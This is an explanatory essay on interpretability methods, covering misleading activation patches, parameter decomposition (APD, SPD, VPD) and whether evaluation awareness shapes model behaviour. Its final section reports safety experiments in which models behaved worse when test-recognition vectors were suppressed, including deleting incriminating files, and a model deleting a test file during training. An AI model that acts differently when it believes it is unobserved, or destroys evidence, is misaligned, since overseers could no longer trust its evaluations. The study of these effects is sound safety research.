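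Makelov and colleagues considered this interpretation for GPT-2 and thought it unlikely. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and by their argument, such a direction should exist in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. They concede that this does not rule out the interpretation for any particular layer. The result with random weights also suggests that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer learned.

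### Pathways with a known answer

In a trained network, it is hard to prove that a successful patch used the wrong route. Two papers from 2026 deal with this by adding parts whose role is known.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing weights. A direction that combines it with the model's own singular-plural direction can make the subject's gender appear to decide between "is" and "are". Unlike h₂, the singular-plural direction is active in normal runs, but the claimed link from gender to the verb does not exist. This is harder to defend as a discovery about the network than the three-unit case, because whoever built the copy knows that the added neuron affects nothing downstream. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS also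 finds such combinations in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway was inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed a later layer outside its usual range. They could tell which patches had depended on the pathways by switching the pathways off.

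On a task about choosing "he" or "she", planted pathways that showed up as unusual activity in single units supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. The distance between the patched activations and their nearest natural neighbours was worse than chance at identifying these cases.

Without planted pathways, the problem was much rarer. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on unusual activity in later units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for grammatical agreement when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. They patched the residual stream, so the low figures fit Makelov and colleagues' advice to patch there. But Liu and Chen's method often misses pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the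 true rates could be higher.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of each learned direction with the effect of patching the entire state at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect, G, shows what the network itself passes on from there. They measure each effect as the change in the log odds of the second input's answer over the first's, divided by T, the change from replacing the whole input.

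If we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, where the sum is exact, the effects along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ are 4, −4 and 4, and the whole state's effect is 4.

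Let Δ be the change in the state between the two inputs and w the gradient of the output. To a first approximation, the largest effect that any single direction can have is

½ (w·Δ + |w| |Δ|).

With w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), this is ½ (4 + 12.65), or about 8.3. A training method that rewards larger effects would therefore favor a direction with about twice the effect of the unit the model actually uses.

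Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where G equals T exactly. DAS with its usual cross-entropy objective exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model combinations. Its median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T across models. When they started from the same directions but trained them to match T, the median distance from T was 3.0%. The excess therefore depends largely on the training objective.

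They also mapped six smaller models, with each cell covering one region of the sentence at one layer. DAS significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of the 18,221 cells that the change in the input reaches. In one example, a small Qwen model judges a film review, and the cell is the verb "cherished" at layer 10. Patching the whole state there changed the answer by 0.09T, while patching the learned direction changed it by 0.86T. Holding later attention patterns at their original values removed 89% of the learned direction's effect, so most of that effect came from changing where later heads attended.

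DAS changed the output at 4,300 cells where whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect. To allow for redundancy, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each cell together with one other region of the same layer, and counted the extra effect if it was larger. The median DAS effect at these 4,300 cells was 0.04T, but a tenth of the effects were above 0.43T. Training DAS to match G, instead of to produce the second input's answer, brought its effects close to G.

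They recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned effect. Where the whole state has no clear effect, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place. This affects published results on CausalGym, a benchmark of such methods, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. The higher scores had looked like a sign that DAS isolates concepts better.

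The comparison does not identify every illusory direction, as they acknowledge. It misses v in the three-unit network, because v has the same effect as the whole state. It can also wrongly flag a valid direction, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than the whole state, at 140.7% against 123.6%. The whole state can also have no effect for other reasons, such as redundancy across three or more regions or information that the two inputs share.

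### Can affect and does affect

The derivative of the output with respect to h₂ is 2 on every input, so changing h₂ would change the output. But h₂ is zero on every input, so no input changes the output through it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a part like this, which is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour under an intervention. As with the silent filter, whether h₂ counts as a cause of the output depends on which alternative values we allow. If h₂ may take any value, its being zero is a cause of the output, but if it may take only values that occur on real inputs, there is no other value to compare with zero.

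But a dormant part can still contribute a constant, as Yavuz's neurons do. If h₂ were 1 on every input, patching in its value from another input would have no effect, but setting it to zero would lower the output by 2.

A successful patch along a direction shows that the direction can change the output. So Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat usefulness for controlling a model and faithfulness to its computation as separate claims in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. To show that a direction does affect the output on a given input, we also need evidence that the effect travels by a route the model normally uses. Liu and Chen test this by holding later neurons within the ranges they take in normal runs that give the same answer, and measuring how much of the effect remains.

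The same idea works on the three units. Holding h₂ at its usual value of zero returns the output under the illusory patch from 5 to 1, but leaves the effect of patching h₃ intact. In the rotated basis, however, holding d₃ at its usual value of zero cancels the effect of patching h₃ and preserves the effect of patching v. So even a claim about what a part does on one input needs a stated division of the network into parts and a reason for choosing that division.

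## Splitting a language model's weights into pieces that can be left out

In the three-unit network, whether a part counted as unused depended on how one divided the network. Parameter decomposition methods use "unused on this input" to choose the division. Researchers split a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, and look for the split that lets them leave out as many pieces as possible on each input without changing the output. The definition of "unused" matters more here than in an ordinary ablation study, because a poor definition produces the wrong pieces as well as wrong conclusions about which ones are unused. Since January 2025, researchers have twice replaced the test they use to enforce the definition.

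### Pieces that add up to the original weights

A network applies the same weights to every input, but some of them can still be called unused on a particular input. Goodfire, where the core developers of the latest method work, gives an example in its *Paper Summary* of a model whose weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that doesn't require this fact, a researcher should be able to delete it from the weights without making the model's answer worse.

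Such a fact probably doesn't sit in a single entry of a single matrix, so the pieces have to be more flexible than that. The two later methods write each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + leftover.

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v, multiplies u by the result, and adds that to the weight matrix's output. If the activations have no component along v, removing the piece doesn't change the output. The leftover is the part of the weight matrix that the pieces don't capture.

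There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. For example, a toy network might compress five input numbers into two and then reconstruct them, with usually only one of the five being non-zero. Two rank-one pieces are enough to form its 2 × 5 matrix, but most inputs would need both. With five pieces, one for each column, an input with a single non-zero number needs only one, because the other four multiply zeros.

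### A fixed number of pieces, chosen by gradient

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the earliest of the three methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). In APD, each piece is a full set of weights for the whole network. Checking every combination of ablations would take far too many runs, so the method estimates from the gradient how much each piece matters. If θ is the list of all the weights and P the corresponding list for one piece, the estimated effect of that piece on an output y is

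Σᵢ (∂y/∂θᵢ) × Pᵢ.

The piece's score is the root mean square of this estimate over all the outputs. APD keeps the highest-scoring pieces, a fixed average of k per input, and runs the network on those alone. Training then adjusts the pieces to bring the resulting output closer to the original. It also penalises any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights, as well as pieces that spread over more layers or directions than necessary.

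A piece therefore counts as unused on an input if it isn't among the top k. The method has several drawbacks. Every piece takes as much memory as the original network, and the gradient can be misleading under saturation, as with the attention scores above. The researcher also has to choose k, although the number of pieces an input needs is something the decomposition should reveal.

APD may have split one small network incorrectly. Braun and colleagues had trained the network to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. APD split the matrix that follows the neurons into 100 pieces, roughly one per input, so almost the whole matrix counted as unused when a single input was active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, applied their newer method to the same task and found 50 pieces that mostly work together as one large mechanism.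 They think this result is right and that APD's k was badly chosen. Their evidence is indirect, since nobody knew in advance how the matrix worked, but the newer pieces reproduce the network's computations more cleanly.

### A split that is only a lookup table

When APD runs the network on the top k pieces, it removes all the others completely and at the same time. This is the joint-removal test, which fails to detect pairs that cancel, as in y = 1 + A − B. The test has a much bigger weakness when the pieces themselves can be chosen, because someone can invent pieces that pass it but have nothing to do with how the network works.

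Bushnaq and colleagues construct such a case in the VPD paper, which describes the latest of the three methods. For each input in the training data, they make up a separate piece that produces the right output on that input, and they label it important only there. They then add one more piece, labeled unimportant on every input, so that the pieces sum to the original weights. Exactly one piece is now important on each training input, and removing all the others together leaves the output unchanged, but the pieces amount to a lookup table of the training data.

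A network with two weights is enough to show this. Let y = x₁ + x₂, so the weights are (1, 1), and let the training data be the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), both with output 3. The invented piece for the first input is (3, 0), the piece for the second is (0, 3), and the extra piece is (−2, −2). The three pieces add up to (1, 1). The table shows the output on the input (1, 2).

| Pieces kept | Resulting weights | Output on (1, 2) |
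|---|---|---|
| All three | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Only the first input's piece | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Both inputs' pieces | (3, 3) | 9 |
| The first input's piece and the extra piece | (1, −2) | −3 |

The first input's piece triples one number and ignores the other, while the real network adds them. On a new input, (2, 2), the piece gives 6 instead of 4. Joint removal compares only the first two rows, where the output is the same, so it doesn't reject the claim that the other pieces are unused on the first input. The any-combination test rejects that claim because it also covers the last two rows, where the output changes.

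Braun and colleagues had already described a similar invented split in an appendix to their paper, where they also stated the stricter any-combination requirement. APD's training did not enforce this requirement, but they checked one toy network afterwards by removing unused pieces in random combinations.

### Merging the explanations of single inputs

The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine what they learn from separate inputs. Suppose that the set of pieces S₁ is enough for input x₁ and the set S₂ is enough for x₂. If both sets pass the any-combination test, then

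y(x₁; S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ y(x₁; S₁) and y(x₂; S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ y(x₂; S₂),

where S₁ ∪ S₂ contains every piece in either set. This follows because the pieces that S₂ adds were unimportant on x₁, so keeping them there makes no difference. In the lookup table, by contrast, combining the two explanations gives 9 instead of 3.

In principle, a researcher could explain the model's behavior on single prompts, combine those explanations into an account of how it closes brackets or chooses pronouns, and continue until the account covers the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

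### Causal importance and random ablation

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), the method of Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, replaces the gradient scores and the fixed k with a number for each piece on each input. This number is the piece's causal importance, g, which lies between 0 and 1 and sets a lower limit on how much of the piece must remain. The mask, m, is the fraction that does remain:

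m = g + (1 − g) × s, with s anywhere between 0 and 1.

If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays whole. If g = 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If g = 0.3, at least 30% of the piece must stay. The ablated matrix is the sum of the pieces, each multiplied by its own mask, and the importances are correct on an input x if

y(x; ablated weights) ≈ y(x; original weights) for every choice of the numbers s.

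When every importance is 0 or 1, this is the any-combination test applied to the pieces with importance 0. Like the Galles-Pearl definition of irrelevance, it covers different settings of the other variables, but the only changes it allows are ablations of the unimportant pieces, so a piece can count as unused on one input and used on another.

There are too many choices of s to try them all, so SPD draws s at random at each training step and penalises any change in the output. It does this with masks on all the matrices at once and also on one matrix at a time, because masking them all at once is noisy. This penalty alone would allow every piece to have an importance of 1, so another penalty pushes the importances towards 0. As in APD, a further term trains the pieces to add up to the original weights. A small network for each piece predicts its importance from how far the incoming activations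 extend along v.

SPD uses less memory than APD because its pieces are rank-one matrices. It also did better on networks whose mechanisms were known in advance. On the toy network with five inputs, both methods found pieces that matched the columns of the matrix, but APD's were about 10% too short and SPD's were almost exactly the right length.

A piece's causal importance can differ from the effect of removing it. Bushnaq and colleagues note in the SPD paper that a network may repair itself after losing an important piece, so that its output doesn't depend on that piece. For example, if one component is a complete backup for another, one of the two needs an importance of 1 even though removing it alone changes nothing.

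### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks can miss combinations that matter. Suppose 1,000 pieces have an importance of 0, and on this input half raise the output by 0.01 each and half lower it by 0.01 each. Removing them all leaves the output unchanged. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.09, because most of the effects cancel. But removing only the pieces that lower the output raises it by 5, and random sampling will practically never find that combination.

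This became a practical problem when researchers moved from toy networks to language models. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that if they trained without a worst-case search, they could later find masks for which the reconstruction was worse than chance. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) therefore adds such a search. An optimiser adjusts the numbers s step by step to make the output as different as possible from the original, and training then changes the pieces and their importances to reduce the difference. The training objective has five terms:

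- Worst-case reconstruction penalises changes in the output under the masks that the optimiser finds.
- Random reconstruction does the same under random masks, so that training doesn't stall early or neglect ordinary cases.
- Importance minimality pushes the importances towards 0.
- Frequency minimality charges more than twice as much for a piece that is important twice as often, which encourages training to split up a piece that does two unrelated jobs.
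- The last term keeps the leftover small. The leftover always has an importance of 0, so the output should survive its removal too.

VPD also replaces the small predictors with one large network that takes the activations from every layer as input. A predictor given only a piece's input has limited information about whether later layers will use the piece's output.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

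Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 stayed alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 pieces, or 2.1% of those alive, had an importance above 0 at each token. Of these, 92 were in the last layer and only 19 in the second.

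If the importances are right, ablating the remaining 98% should not harm the model's performance. The table gives the model's average loss in nats on new text under different masks (lower is better). The leftover is removed in every case. For each loss, the last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached that loss.

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
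|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance itself used as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing every piece with an importance of 0 raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, which means the model typically gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability. The pieces labelled unimportant therefore contribute something when taken together. The increase is fairly small for a decomposition in which each token needs only 205 pieces, but the model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training.

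Bushnaq and colleagues could have nearly eliminated this loss in performance by training directly to reduce it. They chose not to, because a decomposition can, like the lookup table, score well when pieces are removed together without describing the model's computation.

The worst-case test gives a less favourable result. The test ran the optimiser on 128 passages of 512 tokens and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions. The optimiser could alter only the leftover and the pieces whose importance was below 1.

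| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave each of its 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the optimiser has found a combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose ablation makes the model far worse than uniform guessing. According to Goodfire's summary, searching for such combinations helps ensure that these pieces are "truly irrelevant". The figures support a weaker claim, that the predictions stay roughly the same under random ablation and a short search. The unimportant pieces as a group would fail the any-combination test if it were applied literally.

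### Six pieces or 150

The number of pieces that seem to be involved in a single prediction depends heavily on the test. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that would keep "her" likely, first using the importances directly as masks and then adding random and worst-case masks.

| Masks used to select the pieces | Pieces kept | "her" with importances as masks | "her" with random masks | "her" with worst-case masks |
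|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and worst-case | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and promote pronouns. At least part of this account is correct, since removing one of the six from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The six are also enough to predict "her" when all the other pieces are removed. But if only some of the others are removed, the prediction can collapse, because the six do nothing to suppress computations that favour other words. Someone who only tested removing all the other pieces together would wrongly conclude that nothing else in the model affects the prediction. Selecting pieces with random masks alone gave a set of 14, which also fell below 0.0005 in the worst case.

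Bushnaq and colleagues infer that all 150 pieces probably play some role, since the optimisation would otherwise have dropped them. That inference depends on how well the optimisation worked. The set may also be incomplete. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than one close to the original 0.586, so it could discard pieces that normally lower that probability. With only the 150 pieces, the probability rises to 1.000, a large change from the original output. The selection therefore can't show that the discarded pieces had no effect on the prediction.

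A second prompt shows how joint removal can hide a layer's involvement. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and a search with worst-case masks keeps 158 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues tested what happens without the pieces in this set that belong to the output matrix of the second attention layer. Removing them from the full model lowered the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the set of 158 and applying worst-case masks to the rest gave 0.021. But when the researchers also removed all the unimportant pieces, the probability stayed at about 1.000. The layer seems unnecessary in that stripped-down model, although the real model's prediction depends on it.

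### Active but unimportant

A piece can respond strongly to an input and still have an importance of 0. Bushnaq and colleagues define a piece's activation as

|u| × (v · a),

where a is the list of activations that enter the matrix and |u| is the length of u. This is a local measure, since it gives the size of what the piece adds at that point in the network. Causal importance depends on everything that happens afterwards, including whether later layers ignore or suppress the contribution.

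One piece in the third MLP responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activations on "do" and the first "like" are 12.7 and 19.1, and its predicted importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its predicted importance is 0. The piece still adds something there, but that contribution is predicted to be dispensable.

The two measures differ more sharply for the perfect eraser from the section on self-repair, y = A + B with B = −A. If B is left intact, it cancels A however much one ablates A, so A can have an importance of 0. Removing B while keeping A changes the output, so B needs an importance of 1. Causal importance therefore counts B as used and A as unused, even though B only cancels A on this input. This correctly identifies what one can leave out, but it does not describe what each component did during the run.

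### How much robustness to ask for

A decomposition that preserves the model's output under every possible combination of ablations would be ideal for merging explanations, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring this can rule out good decompositions. Their example is a theoretical type of network that contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of the circuits on any input. Because the circuits share neurons, each idle circuit adds a little interference to the output. The interference from different circuits is unrelated and mostly cancels, so the network works well. But an optimiser free to choose any combination of ablations could change the output by removing only the idle circuits whose interference is negative.

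The 1,000 pieces in the earlier example would behave this way if their effects changed sign at random from one input to another. A combination that shifts the output by 5 on one input would then shift it by only about 0.2 on the next. If the effects had the same signs on every input, the same combination would shift the output substantially on all of them, and the decomposition would have a systematic flaw.

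Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish noise from flaws by making the optimiser use the same numbers s for all the passages in a test batch. During training they use a method that needs less compute and carries the numbers over between batches, so that the optimiser can't tailor them to a particular text. They justify this by how researchers are likely to use a decomposition. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, will apply one mask to all inputs, and that mask is unlikely to match the noise on more than a few of them.

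This rule makes sense for editing a model, but it weakens the claim about any single input, because a combination that breaks the output on one passage may not count against the decomposition if it does little harm to the other 127. The princess prompt was only one passage, so sharing was impossible. Bushnaq and colleagues instead let the optimiser change only pieces that had an importance above 0 for the prompt as a whole, and gave the rest random masks. The figure of 150 therefore assumes that the first selection was roughly right.

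They don't claim to know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations a researcher might realistically perform, and on which inputs, and requiring the decomposition to be robust to those. Merging explanations requires less than full robustness, because it involves only combinations of pieces that are important on other inputs. They propose directing the optimiser towards such combinations in future work.

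They also concede that the idle circuits in the toy case "really are *somewhat* involved" in producing the output. They think leaving these circuits out is still worthwhile, because it makes the description much shorter and less accurate only in very rare cases. An importance of 0 therefore means that a piece's involvement is small enough to ignore for most purposes, and how small it must be depends on what the researcher wants to do.

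### Limits of a predicted importance

VPD uses a separate network to predict importances rather than measuring them directly. Judging by its dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it describes. It also reads the whole passage, including tokens after the one whose importances it is predicting. Training corrects its errors only on the masks that the random draws and the optimiser produce. To support a claim about a particular piece on a particular prompt, a researcher should therefore ablate the piece on that prompt, both alone and in combination with others.

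Where several answers satisfy the definition, the training objective determines which one is chosen. In the redundant network y = min(1, A + B), the importances of A and B must add up to at least 1. The minimality term raises each importance to a power p and adds the results, and p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, the term is 0.5 if each component has importance 0.5 and 1 if only one is kept, so minimising it favours splitting the importance. At p = 0.4, splitting gives about 1.52 and keeping only one still gives 1, so minimising the term favours treating one component as essential and the other as unused. The frequency term then favours keeping whichever component is needed less often on other text, a criterion unrelated to this input.

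The method also treats importance as mostly yes or no, although pieces affect the output by different amounts. Bushnaq and colleagues propose training a predictor that ranks pieces by how much leaving them out reduces accuracy, so a reader could choose between a short, rough description and a long, accurate one.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that working with weights avoids having to choose a replacement value for activations. But removing a piece is still a kind of zero ablation, so its effect may come from removing a constant, as with Yavuz's neurons. In the bracket example, removing almost all the selected pieces in the last attention layer's output matrix lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing one more piece destroys the prediction. They think this piece mainly keeps activations at their usual size, and compare it to a bias, a constant that a layer adds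 on every input.

The rank-one pieces may also be too small. Several of them can belong to one mechanism, and VPD groups them only after training. During training, it requires the output to be preserved when each piece is removed separately. This may be too strict for pieces that always act together, such as the cancelling pair when it forms one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how often this matters.

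Bushnaq and colleagues got different pieces when they repeated the decomposition with different random starting points. They matched each piece with the most similar one from another run, and the average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 would mean identical pieces and untrained pieces score 0.01. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, finding that a piece was unused in one decomposition isn't enough to show that the model didn't use a certain computation. A researcher would have to check that other decompositions lead to the same conclusion. The only language model they have decomposed in this way on natural text is also very small, with about 28 million parameters outside its embedding, the table that converts tokens into activations.

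## Is awareness of being tested involved in this behaviour?

The first section described a model that still refuses a request after a researcher ablates a direction that tracks whether it is being tested. To conclude from this that the model's recognition of the test played no part in the refusal, researchers would have to:

1. find the components that carry the recognition;
2. show that the set is complete;
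3. suppress those components;
4. show that the model no longer recognises the test;
5. show that the behaviour is unchanged, within a tolerance chosen in advance.

The second step is the hardest, because the model may represent the test redundantly. The fourth step can partly substitute for it. If the model has stopped recognising the test, the researchers don't need to have found every component involved. But they need a measure of recognition that doesn't depend on the components they suppressed, because a probe that reads the suppressed direction will show a drop even if the model still represents the test elsewhere.

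### What counts as recognising a test

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 models with downloadable weights. In one, the models had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance.

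Some of this success came from the format of the prompts. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format independently of whether the prompt came from a test, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Researchers who look for a recognition direction by comparing benchmark questions with ordinary chats may find one that represents multiple-choice layout, and they would learn little about awareness of being tested by suppressing it.

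Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of awareness across the models, including the transcript task, an activation probe, and how much framing changed compliance with harmful requests. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant. Models that were better at identifying test transcripts changed their compliance less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79). Even if a researcher shows that a model no longer recognises tests in one way, it may therefore still recognise them in another.

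### Decodable information and used information

Probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of up to 0.86. On the transcript task, the probe did better than the model's own answers in nearly every model, and it detected the difference even in models whose answers were close to chance. In another experiment, rewording the prompts lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy at classifying them from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98.

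These results show that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. In the three-unit network from the section on dormant pathways, one could read the input perfectly from the first unit, although its output weight is zero. The rewording experiment suggests a similar gap, since the answers got worse while the decodable signal stayed almost intact.

To test whether a model uses the signal, researchers often steer it, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations during a run or subtracting one. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers and changed its results on three tasks:

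- The AUROC for telling test transcripts from real ones fell by up to 0.123.
- The success rate of harmful requests rose by 7.5 percentage points when they steered towards "evaluation" and fell by 7.5 when they steered towards "deployment".
- On a set of questions about whether the model was under its developer's oversight, a discrimination score went from −0.05 to 0.945, and the model labelled every deployment prompt as evaluation.

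Matched random vectors had none of these effects, so the direction influences behaviour. It is less clear whether the direction works by making the model believe it is being tested. In a separate experiment on 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response lowered average compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points, whereas steering towards "evaluation" raised it. The vector may represent something closer to "this is only hypothetical", a framing that raised compliance in some models.

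Steering at a single layer changed the transcript scores of three other models by no more than 0.017. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the effect requires several layers, although the single-layer and multi-layer results come from different models. Someone who had tried only one layer might have concluded that the signal was unused.

### Tests on Claude models

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes a suppression experiment with 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In normal runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action.

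The researchers then subtracted vectors related to being tested. Some were features from a sparse autoencoder, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others were differences between the model's activations on paired sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Subtracting any of these vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Subtracting ten random features produced no misaligned actions.

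In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With one of the vectors suppressed, it deleted them. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the original refusal, but also considers that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

The results varied between datasets. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, misaligned actions rose from none to one or a few. On a test about financial crimes they stayed at zero, but the model had mentioned being tested in only 10% of those runs, so there may have been less awareness of being tested to suppress. The effect on the honeypot prompts was much larger in an earlier version of the model.

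Anthropic also looked for evidence that the features matter without intervention. Researchers collected 1,000 responses from the earlier version and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, feature activation predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the features play a part in normal runs, but the association is weak, and prompts that activate them more may differ in other ways.

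Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on later models. It reports that in Claude Opus 4.5, random features had similar but weaker effects, so some of the change probably came simply from disturbing the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made control vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, and it used the same kind of control for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The table includes results from automated audits, in which another model tests the target model in many scenarios.

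| Model | Suppressed vectors | Control vectors | Misaligned behaviour under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Features and sentence-pair differences | Ten random features | Honeypots: up from 0% to at most 8–9%. Financial crimes: still 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Features and sentence-pair differences, middle layer | Random features | Audits: modest rise. Blackmail test: slight rise. Two other agentic tests: no change |
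| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four prompt-pair differences, all layers | Unrelated sentence pairs | Audits: moderate rise with one vector. Three agentic tests: near zero |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Three prompt-pair differences, all layers | Unrelated sentence pairs | Audits: moderate rise with all three |

Unless the steering itself explains the changes, awareness of being tested played some part in the good behaviour of at least one of these models. The effects are small, and in the two most recent models they mostly concern cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggests that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. If so, it would also check real users' requests, and its awareness could be involved in a refusal without making the test misleading.

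### Was the recognition gone?

In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 went on behaving well after suppression. Anthropic also checked whether the model's awareness of being tested had disappeared. Researchers took the model's activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of each response, used a tool called an activation oracle to describe them in words, and had another model look for signs of awareness in the descriptions. Suppression almost eliminated spoken mentions of a test. Unspoken awareness fell substantially but stayed fairly common, so the fourth step failed, and we cannot conclude from the unchanged behaviour that recognition was irrelevant.

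The check may overstate the remaining awareness because it counted a response as aware if even one of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness. If the oracle had an independent 1% chance of wrongly producing such a description for each token, it would flag about 39% of responses from a model with no awareness.

Two measures of unspoken awareness can also disagree. Anthropic measured it in Claude Mythos Preview with a similar tool that describes activations and with a probe trained on prompts with and without statements like "this is a test", and the two were only weakly correlated. Awareness, either spoken or indicated by the descriptions, appeared in 7.6% of audit turns and in roughly 0.3% of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company. The low rate in coding work suggests that the tool doesn't raise false alarms everywhere, although coding sessions may resemble tests less than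 the audits do.

The same tool found unspoken references to a grader in some of the model's training runs, including one in which it deleted a test file. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether this awareness affected what the model did. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

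### When the steering vector affects refusal directly

A steering vector can change behaviour without acting through the recognition it is supposed to control. Let T be how strongly the activations represent being tested, and R how strongly they promote refusal by some other route. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse is

y = bT + 2R,

where b is the influence of recognition on refusal. If b = 0, recognition has no influence.

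| Effect of the steering vector | b | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers T by 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers T by 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Lowers T by 0.8 and R by 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Lowers T by 0.8 and raises R by 0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |

Overlap can create a false effect or hide a real one. In the third row, refusal falls although recognition has no influence on it. In the fourth, recognition does influence refusal, but the vector's two effects cancel, so the researcher sees no change.

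Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its vectors might "bundle" awareness with ethical behaviour, but thought this unlikely because the sentence pairs did not mention good or bad conduct. One of the vectors later used on Claude Mythos Preview contrasts agents that behave differently when observed with agents that do not, so the argument is weaker for that vector.

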